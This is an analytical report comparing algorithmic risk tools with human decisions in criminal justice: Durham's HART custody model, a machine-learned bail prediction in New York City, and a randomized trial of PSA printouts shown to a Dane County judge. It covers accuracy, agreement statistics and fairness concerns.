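Geoffrey Barnes of the University of Cambridge built HART with the force, using about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012. *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016) describes the tool and its first tests. Sheena Urwin led the project as the force's head of criminal justice, and Barnes supervised her thesis, so neither was an outside evaluator.

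HART put each suspect in one of three groups:

- High risk: a new serious offence within two years, such as murder, grievous bodily harm, robbery, or a sexual or firearms offence.
- Moderate risk: a new offence, but no serious one.
- Low risk: no new offence.

HART used a random forest of 509 decision trees to make a forecast from 34 facts about a suspect, mostly their criminal history. Each tree, built from a random selection of past cases and facts, cast one vote for low, moderate or high risk, and the level with the most votes became the forecast. HART forecast low risk for one suspect by a margin of two votes, with 198 for low, 196 for moderate and 115 for high. Police later arrested that suspect for arson with intent to endanger life and for grievous bodily harm.

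A court acquitted the suspect, but the case still counts as a serious offence that HART missed, because HART's accuracy is measured against arrests rather than convictions. Urwin examined three such misses, and none ended in a conviction.

The force also decided that a low forecast for someone who then commits a serious offence was much worse than a high forecast for someone who does not reoffend. Barnes therefore built the forest to accept more of the second error, which Urwin calls cautious, to reduce the first, which she calls dangerous. In the original data, HART wrongly forecast high risk for 2.8 suspects for every serious offender it placed in a lower group.

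The moderate forecast mattered most in practice. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) explain in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* that it made a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a programme that offered a way to avoid prosecution. Suspects with high or low forecasts were not eligible.

### The 2013 validation

Urwin tested HART on all 14,882 custody events from 2013, none of which Barnes had used to build it. The table gives each combination of forecast and outcome as a share of those events.

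| HART forecast | Serious offence | Lesser offence only | No new offence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | 6.3% | 10.0% | 2.2% | 18.5% |
| **Moderate** | 4.9% | 32.5% | 13.6% | 51.0% |
| **Low** | 0.7% | 5.8% | 24.0% | 30.5% |
| **Total** | 11.9% | 48.3% | 39.8% | 100% |

In the 2013 data, HART's forecasts were right 62.8% of the time, down from an estimated 68.5% in the data used to build it. Forecasting moderate risk for everyone would have been right 48% of the time. HART had forecast high risk for 52.7% of the suspects who went on to commit a serious offence, down from 72.6% in the original data.

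Urwin suggests that offending had changed, since recorded violence and sexual offences rose in Durham during the follow-up period. That may be part of the explanation, but the share of suspects with a new serious offence rose only from 11.2% to 11.9%. The original accuracy estimate was probably also too high. Barnes tested each tree on events that were not used to build it, but many suspects had several arrests, so a tree could be tested on someone whose other arrests had helped to build it. A similar forest for American probationers lost even more accuracy on new data, with accuracy for the high-risk group falling from 61.4% to 35.0%.

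Only 2.4% of low forecasts preceded a serious offence, almost the same as in the original data, and Urwin concludes that HART became more cautious when offending changed. But the model doesn't change once it is built, and the evidence for extra caution is mixed. The number of wrong high forecasts per missed serious offender fell from 2.8 to 2.2. Most of the newly missed offenders were forecast as moderate risk, and the moderate group's share of all serious offenders rose from 20% in the original data to 41% in 2013. Urwin treats a moderate forecast for a future serious offender as the milder kind of dangerous error, but it was the one that made the offender eligible for Checkpoint.

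Press coverage made HART look more accurate than it was. The BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* reported that HART's low-risk forecasts were 98% accurate and its high-risk forecasts 88% accurate. Those figures treat only the most extreme misses as errors, so a high-risk forecast counts as accurate if the suspect had any new offence. By HART's own definition of high risk, 34% of its high-risk forecasts were correct.

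### What the officers forecast

Between 20 September and 9 November 2016, custody officers predicted whether police in the Durham area would arrest each suspect for a new offence within two years and, if so, whether any of the offences would be serious. The two answers put the suspect in one of HART's three groups. The software hid HART's forecast, so the officers could not have copied it.

The exercise produced 888 pairs of forecasts. It excluded juveniles because of other research in the force. Officers skipped the questions in about a fifth of eligible cases, perhaps including some they found hard to predict. Urwin published the results as percentages, and the counts below are calculated from them.

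| | Officer: high | Officer: moderate | Officer: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HART: high** | 14 | 102 | 18 | 134 |
| **HART: moderate** | 31 | 354 | 118 | 503 |
| **HART: low** | 12 | 108 | 131 | 251 |
| **Total** | 57 | 564 | 267 | 888 |

HART and the officers agreed on 499 suspects, or 56.2%. The agreement expected by chance is 45.4%, the sum across the three categories of HART's share of forecasts multiplied by the officers' share. Kappa is therefore (0.562 − 0.454)/(1 − 0.454) = 0.20.

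This version of kappa counts a disagreement between high and low the same as one between high and moderate. A weighted version, which counts a one-step difference as half a disagreement, gives 0.23. For 30 suspects, one forecast was high and the other low, compared with about 56 expected by chance.

Separating the officers' two questions is more revealing.

| Forecast | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
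|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 56% | 45% | 0.20 |
| Any new offence (high or moderate, against low) | 71% | 59% | 0.30 |
| A serious offence (high, against the rest) | 82% | 80% | 0.06 |

The officers and HART agreed modestly on who would be arrested again, with a kappa of 0.30. That is not far below the 0.36 for COMPAS and the Broward volunteers, even though the volunteers' answers were pooled from 20 people and each Durham forecast came from one officer. On who would commit a serious offence, the officers and HART had the highest raw agreement in the table, but they agreed hardly more often than expected by chance.

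In the 888 cases, officers forecast moderate risk for 64% of suspects, low risk for 30% and high risk for 6%. HART forecast low risk for 28% and high risk for 15%. Officers therefore clearly avoided high forecasts, but they forecast low risk slightly more often than HART did. Oswald and colleagues, whose figures differ slightly, conclude that officers avoided both extremes. Urwin suspects that officers chose the moderate group because a wrong high or low forecast could have serious consequences for the suspect or a future victim.

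HART's built-in caution explains some of the gap in high-risk forecasts, but not most of the disagreement. If the officers had ranked suspects as HART did but been more reluctant to forecast high risk, all 57 of their high-risk suspects would have been among HART's 134, but only 14 were. Across all risk groups, differences in how often the officers and HART used each group made only 77 of the 389 disagreements unavoidable. The other 312 were about which suspects belonged in which group.

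The officers may have had information that HART lacked, because HART used only Durham's own records, while officers could consult national databases and had local knowledge. In seven of the nine cases that Urwin studied in detail, the national systems held something missing from HART's data, such as a longer criminal record or a warning about violence or mental health. This does not show that such information improved the officers' forecasts.

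In 2016 the officers forecast a new offence for 120 of the 251 suspects whom HART classed as low risk. They may have reacted to the violence of the current offence, where HART gave more weight to a short criminal record. In the 2013 data, people in HART's low group had an average of 0.6 earlier offences, against 20 in the moderate group and 32 in the high group, but 41% of them were in custody for a violent offence, a larger share than in either of the other groups. Urwin, who reported these figures, did not analyse which characteristics of suspects went with disagreement. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, though the force held the data to do it.

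### Which forecasts were more accurate

The thesis could not compare accuracy because the two-year forecast period had not yet ended. Later press reports relied on a comparison in a preliminary report by Barnes, which Thompson (2022) describes in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*. Barnes's report covered people brought into custody between September 2016 and October 2017. HART's forecasts were right 53.8% of the time and the officers' forecasts 52.2%.

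Thompson gives no sample size, agreement rate or three-by-three table, and the full study that Barnes planned does not seem to have been published. A gap of 1.6 percentage points could easily be due to chance in a sample of 888, though perhaps not in one of several thousand. It is also unclear whether officers always made their forecasts without seeing HART's. Accounts date HART's live use from 2017 or 2018, so some officers could have seen its forecasts before the period ended.

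Accuracy in the disputed cases has not been published either, but the totals limit what it could be. If HART and the officers agreed 56% of the time, as they did in 2016, then HART was right in about four more of every 100 disputed cases than the officers were. HART could have been right in at most about 52 of those 100 cases, and the officers in at most about 48. Both could have been right much less often, because with three risk groups HART and an officer can disagree and both be wrong.

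Thompson also reports that HART had forecast high risk for 89.8% of the people who later returned to custody for a serious offence, and the officers for 81.2%. The officers' figure is hard to believe because they forecast high risk for only 6% of suspects. If about 12% of suspects went on to a serious offence, as in 2013, the officers could have identified little more than half of them. Both percentages probably measure something else, such as the share of high-risk forecasts that were followed by a new offence of any kind. In the 2013 data, that share was 88% for HART.

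*FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police*, by the campaign group Fair Trials, is too harsh in calling 53.8% accuracy no better than flipping a coin, because a random choice among three risk groups would be right only a third of the time. The better comparison is with forecasting moderate risk for everyone, which would have been right 48% of the time if outcomes were like those of 2013. Both HART and the officers probably did slightly better than that.

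The outcomes may also have depended on what officers did. A suspect in prison has less opportunity to be arrested. Checkpoint was meant to prevent the offences that a moderate forecast predicted, so if it succeeded, some sound forecasts would look like errors.

*Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 31 direct comparisons in which tools were generally more accurate than unstructured human judgement. In Durham, HART was also more accurate than the officers, but only slightly. It was at a disadvantage because its training data included no arrests after 2012. Barnes took the figures as evidence that officers' judgement was useful, but he also valued HART for applying the same rules to everyone.

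### Postcodes and the end of HART

Two of the 34 facts HART used concerned where a suspect lived. They were the first part of the postcode and a neighbourhood profile from the consumer data company Experian, which used labels such as "Disconnected Youth" and "Asian Heritage".

Critics feared that the postcodes would penalize people from poor areas and create a feedback loop. Police might send more officers to areas with many high-risk forecasts and make more arrests there, and a later version of HART trained on those arrests would then rate people from those areas as more dangerous. Oswald and colleagues acknowledged this risk. WIRED UK reported in *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions* that the force was removing the postcode field, which left the neighbourhood profile in the model.

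Urwin found a strong statistical association between postcode and forecast, but that does not show how much postcode added once HART had a suspect's criminal record. The same objection applies to a predictor that drew less attention, the number of intelligence reports the police held on a suspect, regardless of their quality. The average was 71 reports in the high-risk group and 2 in the low-risk group. Removing both predictors would not have settled the matter, because arrests were also the outcome HART forecast.

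The force stopped using HART in September 2020, though Fair Trials and Kent and colleagues give the year as 2021. It cited the resources needed to keep refining and refreshing the model under proper ethical and legal oversight. HART did need refreshing because its accuracy had fallen, and this meant continuing work on a tool that had barely outperformed the officers.

By then HART had assessed about 12,200 people, many of them more than once. Fair Trials says those with high-risk forecasts were probably prosecuted instead of being offered Checkpoint, but the force has not released figures on what happened to them. Urwin told MPs in December 2017 that officers did go against the forecasts, though she could not say how often.

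## Bail judges and a machine-learned prediction in New York City

Bail judges in New York City record only a decision, unlike custody officers in Durham, who wrote down a forecast for each suspect. Anyone comparing the judges with a tool therefore has to infer from their decisions how they ranked defendants by risk. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017; final journal version 2018) shows how to do much of this without guessing how detained defendants would have behaved.

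New York suited the comparison because its bail law was unusually narrow. Judges were supposed to consider only whether the defendant would miss a court date, not guilt, punishment or the chance of a new crime. This reduces the omitted payoff problem, though judges may not have followed the law. The paper uses "crime" as shorthand for a missed court date in New York, so its much-quoted reductions in crime are mainly reductions in missed court dates.

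### The cases and the model

The data cover arrests between November 2008 and November 2013. In 758,027 of them, a judge had to decide whether to release the defendant before trial. Most of the others ended at the first hearing or began with a police ticket that let the person go home. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, counting those who paid bail, and 15.2% of those released missed court.

Kleinberg and colleagues trained their model on 443,751 cases, tested it on 110,938 and set aside 203,338 for a final check. The model used gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, fits each one to the errors of the earlier trees and adds up the results. It learned only from released defendants, and its inputs were the current charge, the criminal record (including earlier missed court dates) and age, but not race.

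The tree-based model's AUC was 0.707, about the same as the PSA's for missed court dates in New Mexico. An ordinary logistic regression would also have improved on the judges' decisions, but the tree-based model's gain was about 25% larger. Only 30.6% of the cases that one method placed in the riskiest 1% were also in the other's. People whom only the tree-based model placed there missed court 54% of the time, compared with 40% for those whom only the regression placed there.

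No judge saw these predictions, but the judges had a recommendation from the city's official tool, a six-item checklist. The comparison is therefore between the model and judges who already had some statistical help.

### Risky defendants whom judges released

Judges and the model mostly agreed about low-risk defendants, and judges released over 90% of them. They disagreed more about the riskiest defendants. The riskiest 1% had an average predicted risk of 62.6%, yet judges released 48.5% of them. Of those released, 56.3% missed court, 62.7% were rearrested, and 4.8% were arrested for murder, rape or robbery. So the people judges released from this group were mostly not safe defendants whom the model had wrongly rated as risky.

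The release rate falls as predicted risk rises, but it levels off near the top of the risk range. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with 48%.

This doesn't prove that the judges misjudged anyone. A judge who considers jail before trial very harmful might knowingly release people with a 60% risk. Such a judge should detain only people who are even riskier, but we can't tell from one judge's records whether that happened, because we can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released.

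### Starting from a lenient judge

Kleinberg and colleagues worked around this by comparing judges with one another. Cases go to whichever judge is working that day, so within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants on average. The recorded facts about the defendants support this. If a strict judge ranks defendants well and differs only in detaining people at a lower level of risk, the extra people she detains should be the riskiest of those whom a lenient judge releases.

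Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 140 miss court, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 115 miss court. A researcher ranks the lenient judge's 900 by predicted risk and removes the 100 with the highest risk, as if a court had jailed them. All 100 were actually released, so the records show how many missed court, which in this example is 50.

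| | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 140 |
| Strict judge | 800 | 115 |
| Lenient judge, then the 100 riskiest jailed | 800 | 90 |
| Lenient judge, then the 45 riskiest jailed | 855 | 115 |

Jailing 100 more people prevented 25 missed court dates when the strict judge chose them and 50 when they were chosen by predicted risk. The last row assumes that 25 of the 45 riskiest people missed court. Under that assumption, jailing those 45 would match the strict judge's result with fewer than half as many extra jailings. The exercise never releases anyone the lenient judge detained, so it doesn't require estimating whether those people would have missed court.

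The comparison used 577 courthouse-date combinations, each with at least five judges, and sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, and the strictest group's release rate was 22.3 percentage points lower. The table averages results across the four stricter groups and shows each change relative to the most lenient group.

| | Increase in share jailed | Fall in missed court dates |
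|---|---|---|
| What stricter judges did | 13.0 points | 18.7% |
| Same jailing, by predicted risk | 13.0 points | 32.9% |
| Same fall, by predicted risk | 6.3 points | 18.7% |

The stricter judges drew their extra detainees from the whole range of risk. For every 1,000 defendants, the most lenient group released 829, including 66 of the 120 with the highest predicted risk. The second group detained 66 more people and could have chosen only those 66 high-risk defendants. Instead, it detained about 22 of them and 44 of the 763 lower-risk people whom the lenient judges had released. The stricter judges did better than chance, jailing a third of the available high-risk people and about 6% of the others, but they still released most of the high-risk people.

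### Facts that only the judge sees

This comparison could credit the model with the skill of lenient judges, because a lenient judge makes the first of its two selections. If lenient judges were especially good at reading defendants in court, they would already have detained the people whose danger doesn't show in the records, and the group they released would be safer than predicted. The method therefore assumes that released defendants with the same predicted risk are equally likely to miss court whether a lenient or a strict judge released them.

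Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether the most lenient judges screened defendants better than stricter judges did. They trained a model only on people the most lenient judges had released and applied it to people stricter judges had released. If the lenient judges had screened better, the model would have underestimated the risk of the stricter judges' defendants, but its predictions were about right at every level of risk.

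A second check relied on the same judge releasing more people in some courthouses and months than in others. If private information helped judges much in choosing whom to release, the rate of missed court dates among defendants with the same predicted risk should change with the judge's release rate. The estimated change was close to zero. Neither check rules out private information that all judges use equally well, but the comparison between judges doesn't depend on ruling that out.

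### The weight of the current charge

In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account of the 2018 article, judges were most likely to release high-risk people when the current charge was minor, such as a misdemeanor, and they treated low-risk people as high-risk when the charge was serious. The review cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's suggestion that these errors come from availability bias, the habit of giving too much weight to whatever comes to mind most easily, which at a bail hearing would be the charge.

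A less damning explanation is that a judge may think it disproportionate to jail someone for weeks over a shoplifting charge, however likely he is to miss court, but not over a robbery charge. New York law did not encourage that reasoning, but it would lead to the same decisions as a mistaken forecast. To tell the two apart, a test must allow for judges caring about the charge for its own sake. Ashesh Rambachan, an economist at MIT, later developed such a test.

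### A model of the judges

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which defendants judges would jail. It learned only from judges' decisions, not from who missed court. They then repeated the earlier exercise, starting with the defendants the lenient judges had released and jailing people in order of how likely judges were to jail them.

The model that imitated the judges did better than the judges themselves. The second most lenient group of judges jailed a share of defendants 6.6 percentage points higher than the most lenient group did, and cut missed court dates by 9.9%. If the model had chosen the extra defendants to jail, the same increase would have cut missed court dates by 13.4%, and an increase of 4.7 points would have been enough to match the judges' 9.9%. Overall, the model achieved roughly half the gain that came from ranking defendants by predicted risk.

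Such a model reproduces how judges usually respond to the recorded facts and leaves out whatever made them decide differently in a particular case, such as a defendant's manner, a detail in the police report or the judge's mood. If those departures had mostly reflected useful private information, leaving them out should have made the results worse. The results improved, and Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the departures were noise. Part of the gain might have come from pooling many judges, as with the 20 volunteers per defendant in Broward County, so they also built models from one judge's cases at a time, and these also led to better results than the actual decisions.

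"Noise" may be a little strong. The result shows that the departures did harm on balance, as measured by missed court dates. A judge could still have had some useful information but lost its benefit by also reacting to a larger amount of useless information. Departures that served an aim other than preventing missed court dates would also look like noise here.

The second model also showed that judges were least consistent about the riskiest defendants. Among the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk, nearly everyone had a similar, small chance of being jailed. Among the riskiest fifth, the chances varied widely, and some people were about as likely to be released as a low-risk defendant.

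### How much a court might gain

The comparison between judges covers only the effect of jailing more people. A court that ranked everyone by predicted risk would also release some people whom judges now detain, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how those people would have behaved if released. They assumed at first that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded facts.

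On that assumption, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the published gains as up to 24.7% fewer missed court dates with the same number of people in jail, or up to 41.9% less jailing with the same number of missed court dates. For every 1,000 defendants, the judges detained 264, and 113 of the people they released missed court. The first option would lower the number who missed court to about 85, and the second would lower the number detained to about 154.

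The assumption fails if judges made good use of private information, so Kleinberg and colleagues also tried a series of harsher assumptions. The harshest was that everyone whom the most lenient judges detained would have missed court if released. Under that assumption, the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by about 14% (58% of the original gain) or jailing by a little under 19% (44% of the original gain). Much of the benefit remains because most of it comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released and whose outcomes are on record.

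Ranking defendants by predicted risk gave better results than each of the 25 busiest judges. It also worked when the researchers trained the model on earlier years and tested it on the first months of 2013. In a second dataset, of 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009, the corresponding gains were 18.8% and 24.5%, counting either a missed court date or a rearrest as the outcome. That dataset did not include judges' identities, so the researchers could not repeat the comparison of lenient and strict judges.

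All these figures suppose that judges follow the ranking every time. Kleinberg and colleagues present them as the size of the opportunity, and they note that judges who overrode a tool could make the real gain smaller or larger. (Elsewhere, some judges do beat an algorithm, a finding of Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*.)

### Were the judges after something else?

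Judges may have worried about new crimes regardless of the law. Ranking defendants only by their predicted risk of missing court would still have lowered rearrests by 11%, and rearrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13%, with the jail population unchanged. People who miss court are often the same people who get arrested again. A model trained on murder, rape and robbery could have cut rearrests for those crimes by 57%.

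Judges may also have been trying to avoid racial disparities. Under the model's ranking, Black and Hispanic defendants would have made up 90.1% of people in jail, against 88.9% under the judges. Capping each group's share at its level under the judges kept almost all of the gain. Matching the judges is not a demanding standard, though. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) used the same kind of comparison between judges to account for differences in average risk, and attributes two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in the city to the release decisions themselves.

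Two practical objections are also weak. Full jails don't seem to explain why judges released risky people, because holding the model to the actual release rate in each three-month period, even borough by borough, changed the results little. Judges who meant to detain someone might have set bail too low, but that can't explain the defendants they released on recognizance, with no bail to pay. The riskiest 1% of those defendants missed court 59% of the time.

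The hardest objection to answer is that the data leave out jobs and families. A judge might release a risky defendant because he would lose his job in jail or because he has children at home. Kleinberg and colleagues reply by citing a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which eight of 16 judges, chosen at random, received guidelines based on statistical predictions. Those judges' decisions matched the guidelines much more often than the other judges' did. The researchers argue that judges who were already weighing everything they cared about correctly would have ignored the guidelines. This is thin support, since judges might follow an official guideline out of deference or to protect themselves if a release goes wrong.

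### Rambachan's test for prediction mistakes

Even if each of these objections is answered, someone could raise another. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) instead asks whether any set of aims and any private information could justify a judge's decisions. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain the test and its New York City results more plainly.

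Let *a* be the harm, in the judge's own view, of detaining someone who would have come to court, and *b* the harm of releasing someone who misses it. A judge who forecasts accurately should detain a defendant when the risk exceeds

cut-off = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

The cut-off is 50% if the two harms are equal and 67% if a needless detention is twice as bad. A researcher doesn't know *a* or *b*, but whatever they are, the people a judge releases should on average be below her cut-off, and the people she detains above it, at every level of predicted risk. This applies even when the judge has private information. If she releases risky-looking defendants because she knows something reassuring about them, they should usually come to court.

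The risk of detained defendants is unknown, but lenient judges' decisions again put an upper limit on it. Suppose that, among 100 low-risk defendants, the most lenient judges release 95, of whom 5 miss court. Even if the 5 detained defendants would all have missed court too, the total would be at most 10. Another judge with 100 similar defendants releases 80, of whom 4 miss court, so at most 6 of the 20 she detains, or 30%, would have missed it. Suppose also that 40% of the high-risk defendants she releases miss court. Her cut-off would have to be at least 40% to justify those releases and at most 30% to justify those detentions. No cut-off satisfies both conditions, so she has misjudged at least one defendant's risk.

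The argument needs her cut-off to be the same for both groups. If judges could have a different cut-off for every combination of recorded facts, any decision at all would be defensible. Rambachan therefore has to specify which characteristics may affect a judge's aims, and he tries four versions:

- none
- race
- race and age (25 or under, or older)
- race and whether the charge is a felony

The last version addresses the current charge directly, because it allows for the possibility that a judge is stricter with felony defendants for reasons unrelated to risk. Within each group, the test compares ten levels of predicted risk. Splitting defendants by every recorded fact, even with each fact reduced to yes or no, would have left about four cases per combination.

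Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases, at least 5,000 each. At least five of them (20%) made systematic mistakes about the risk that defendants would miss a court date, and this finding held under a range of assumptions about the judges' aims. These judges treated high- and low-risk defendants too much alike, the same kind of mistake that Kleinberg and colleagues had found.

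Rambachan's test identified mistakes by only five of the 25 judges, although ranking defendants by predicted risk had improved on the decisions of all 25. The earlier result relied on estimated outcomes for detained defendants, while Rambachan's test finds a judge mistaken only if no private information could justify her decisions. The other 20 may have predicted risk well, or they may have made mistakes that such a strict test cannot establish.

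It can also err in the other direction. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances. A single parent with nobody to mind the children may be more likely to miss a hearing, but a judge may also be more reluctant to jail her. If the judge releases her out of mercy, the decision could look like a mistaken forecast. The felony version has a similar problem because it treats all felonies alike, and a judge may not.

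A statistical rule would have done at least as well as the judges who failed the test, under a range of views about how harmful jail and missed hearings are. The results of replacing all the judges are less clear, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that they depend on those views. The decisions also predate New York's 2019 change to the conditions for setting bail, and Rambachan and Ludwig leave open whether judges make the same mistakes under the new rules.

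## A randomized trial of showing judges the score in Dane County, Wisconsin

The New York judges never saw the predictions that researchers compared with their decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave the judge a PSA report in about half of first hearings and withheld it in the rest. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) used this trial to examine whether the report changed the judge's decisions, whether it made them more accurate, and how well the tool would have done without a judge.

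### From nine facts to a recommendation

The PSA uses the defendant's age and eight facts about the current charge and past record. The missed-court score and the violence flag have their own point systems, which Imai (2025) lists in slides for a talk with the same title as the article.

| Recorded fact | Missed-court points | Violence-flag points |
|---|---|---|
| Current charge is violent | none | 2, or 3 if aged 20 or under |
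| Another charge pending | 1 | 1 |
| Any prior conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | none | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more | none |
| Missed court date more than two years ago | 1 | none |

The 21-year-old in the earlier PSA example gets 1 missed-court point for his pending charge, 1 for his misdemeanor conviction and 2 for his recent missed hearing. These 4 points convert to a score of 4 out of 6. If his current charge is violent, he also gets 2 violence points for that charge, 1 for the pending charge and 1 for the conviction, and this total of 4 is just enough for the violence flag. If the current charge isn't violent, he has 2 violence points and no flag.

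A local rule then combines the scores into a recommendation of either a signature bond, Dane County's name for release on recognizance, or cash bail, which requires the defendant to deposit money with the court. The rule also considers the county's resources and tolerance for risk, so a recommendation of cash bail is not simply a forecast. Neither decision determines whether a defendant stays in jail, because some defendants pay their cash bail and leave, while some with signature bonds remain in jail because immigration officials or another court want them held.

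### Even and odd case numbers

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the trial worked. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and court staff calculated the PSA for all of them. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the record behind them only if the case number was even. Prosecutors couldn't see or influence the numbering, so the assignment was as good as random.

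In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Defence lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job, family and time in the area, and prosecutors sometimes added details of the criminal record. The judge could therefore learn some of the facts in the PSA without seeing the printout.

The county assigned cases this way from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published results cover 1,891 hearings, about 40% of the cases enrolled, and include only each person's first hearing. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe these results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

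### How the printout changed agreement

The first table shows the hearings in which the judge had no printout.

| Printout withheld | Tool: signature bond | Tool: cash bail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: signature bond** | 510 | 195 | 705 |
| **Judge: cash bail** | 89 | 149 | 238 |
| **Total** | 599 | 344 | 943 |

The second shows the hearings in which the judge had it.

| Printout shown | Tool: signature bond | Tool: cash bail | Total |
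|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: signature bond** | 543 | 162 | 705 |
| **Judge: cash bail** | 70 | 173 | 243 |
| **Total** | 613 | 335 | 948 |

Raw agreement was 69.9% without the printout and 75.5% with it, and kappa was 0.30 and 0.43 respectively. The 5.6-percentage-point difference in raw agreement has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

When the tool and the judge disagreed, the tool was usually stricter. It recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants in the first group, while the judge imposed it on 25%. In 195 of the 284 disagreements (69%), the tool recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond. The share was 70% when the judge had the printout.

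The printout hardly changed how many people got cash bail, because its effects on two groups of cases roughly cancelled out. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it 43% of the time without the printout and 52% of the time with it. When the tool recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail 15% of the time without the printout and 11% of the time with it.

### Measuring errors despite selective labels

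Ben-Michael and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. A false negative is a signature bond followed by a new arrest. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have had no new arrest on a signature bond. Because of selective labels, the records show only the false negatives.

Random assignment gets around part of this problem. Some defendants would have no new arrest if given a signature bond, and their share should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. Each of them gets either a signature bond, which is correct and visible, or cash bail, which is a false positive and invisible. If the visible part is larger in one group, the invisible part must be smaller by the same amount:

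change in false positives = −(change in correct signature bonds)

(The published article prints an intermediate step of this argument with the sign reversed, but its final formula is right.)

The counts from Imai and colleagues show how this works. They come from a slightly earlier version of the data than the 2025 article uses.

| Decision and outcome | Printout withheld | Printout shown |
|---|---|---|
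| Signature bond, new arrest | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

False negatives were 1.1 percentage points lower with the printout. Correct signature bonds were 0.7 points higher, so false positives must have been 0.7 points lower. The combined error rate was therefore about 1.7 points lower, although the total number of errors in each group is unknown.

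That difference could easily be due to chance. On these raw counts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 points fewer errors to about 5.5 points more. The full analysis, which adjusts for the recorded facts about each defendant, also found no significant change in false negatives, false positives or total errors. Nor did it find that the judge became better at choosing which recommendations to override.

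The trial is good evidence against a large gain in accuracy but only weak evidence against a small one, even though Ben-Michael and colleagues call their estimates relatively precise. The printout raised agreement by only 5.6 points. If it changed few other decisions, it could have reduced error by at most about 5.6 points, and only if every change was an improvement. A benefit that modest would have been hard to detect.

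### The tool without a judge

The tool did not decide any case in the trial on its own, so its error rate is harder to compare with the judge's. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on the article, D'Amour (2025) attributes this difficulty to cases in which the tool recommended a signature bond but the judge chose cash bail, because their outcomes are unknown.

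In the group without the printout, there were 89 such cases, along with 195 in which the tool was stricter and the outcome is on record. Suppose police rearrested 60 of the 195, close to the rate for everyone given a signature bond. Following the tool would have avoided 60 false negatives and added 135 false positives, a net increase of 75 errors. The other 89 cases could change that total by 89 in either direction:

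- If none of the 89 would have been rearrested, following the tool would have avoided 89 false positives, leaving 14 fewer errors than the judge made.
- If all 89 would have been rearrested, it would have added 89 false negatives, making 164 more errors than the judge.

The truth could lie anywhere between these bounds, but they can still settle some questions. In this example, the tool adds at least 135 − 89 = 46 false positives, whatever the missing outcomes are. That minimum would be above zero unless police had rearrested at least 106 of the 195.

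The actual bounds are narrower because Ben-Michael and colleagues combined information from both groups. They found that the tool alone would have produced significantly more false positives than the judge, but no clear difference in false negatives. For new arrests, the tool's total error rate was not significantly higher overall, so the claim that it was less accurate depends mainly on the extra cash bail.

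How much that matters depends on how bad each error is. The data favoured the judge if one needless cash bail was counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as one missed new arrest. Below that ratio the result was ambiguous, and the data did not favour the tool at any ratio from 1:100 to 100:1.

The article's preprint, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), also covers missed court dates and violent arrests. For violent arrests, the tool alone made significantly more total errors than the judge, and the judge did better even if a needless cash bail was only 0.35 times as bad as a missed violent arrest. This is less surprising given that only 5% of defendants had a new violent arrest. Almost any recommendation of cash bail therefore counts as an error, and the tool recommended it more often than the judge imposed it.

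Much of the tool's poor performance may therefore come from the local rule rather than the scores. If Dane County changed the rule so that the same scores led to cash bail less often, false positives would fall. This also makes the trial easier to reconcile with the New York study. Kleinberg and colleagues ranked defendants by predicted risk and found large gains with the same number of people in jail, whereas the Dane comparison did not hold the number of cash bail decisions fixed.

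### Results by race and sex

The printout did not significantly change the judge's accuracy for white, non-white, male or female defendants. The next table shows its effect on the judge's decisions, calculated from the counts in Imai and colleagues.

| Share given cash bail | Printout withheld | Printout shown |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 41 of 196 (21%) | 33 of 204 (16%) |
| Men | 197 of 747 (26%) | 210 of 744 (28%) |
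| Non-white defendants | 122 of 447 (27%) | 116 of 441 (26%) |
| White defendants | 116 of 496 (23%) | 127 of 507 (25%) |

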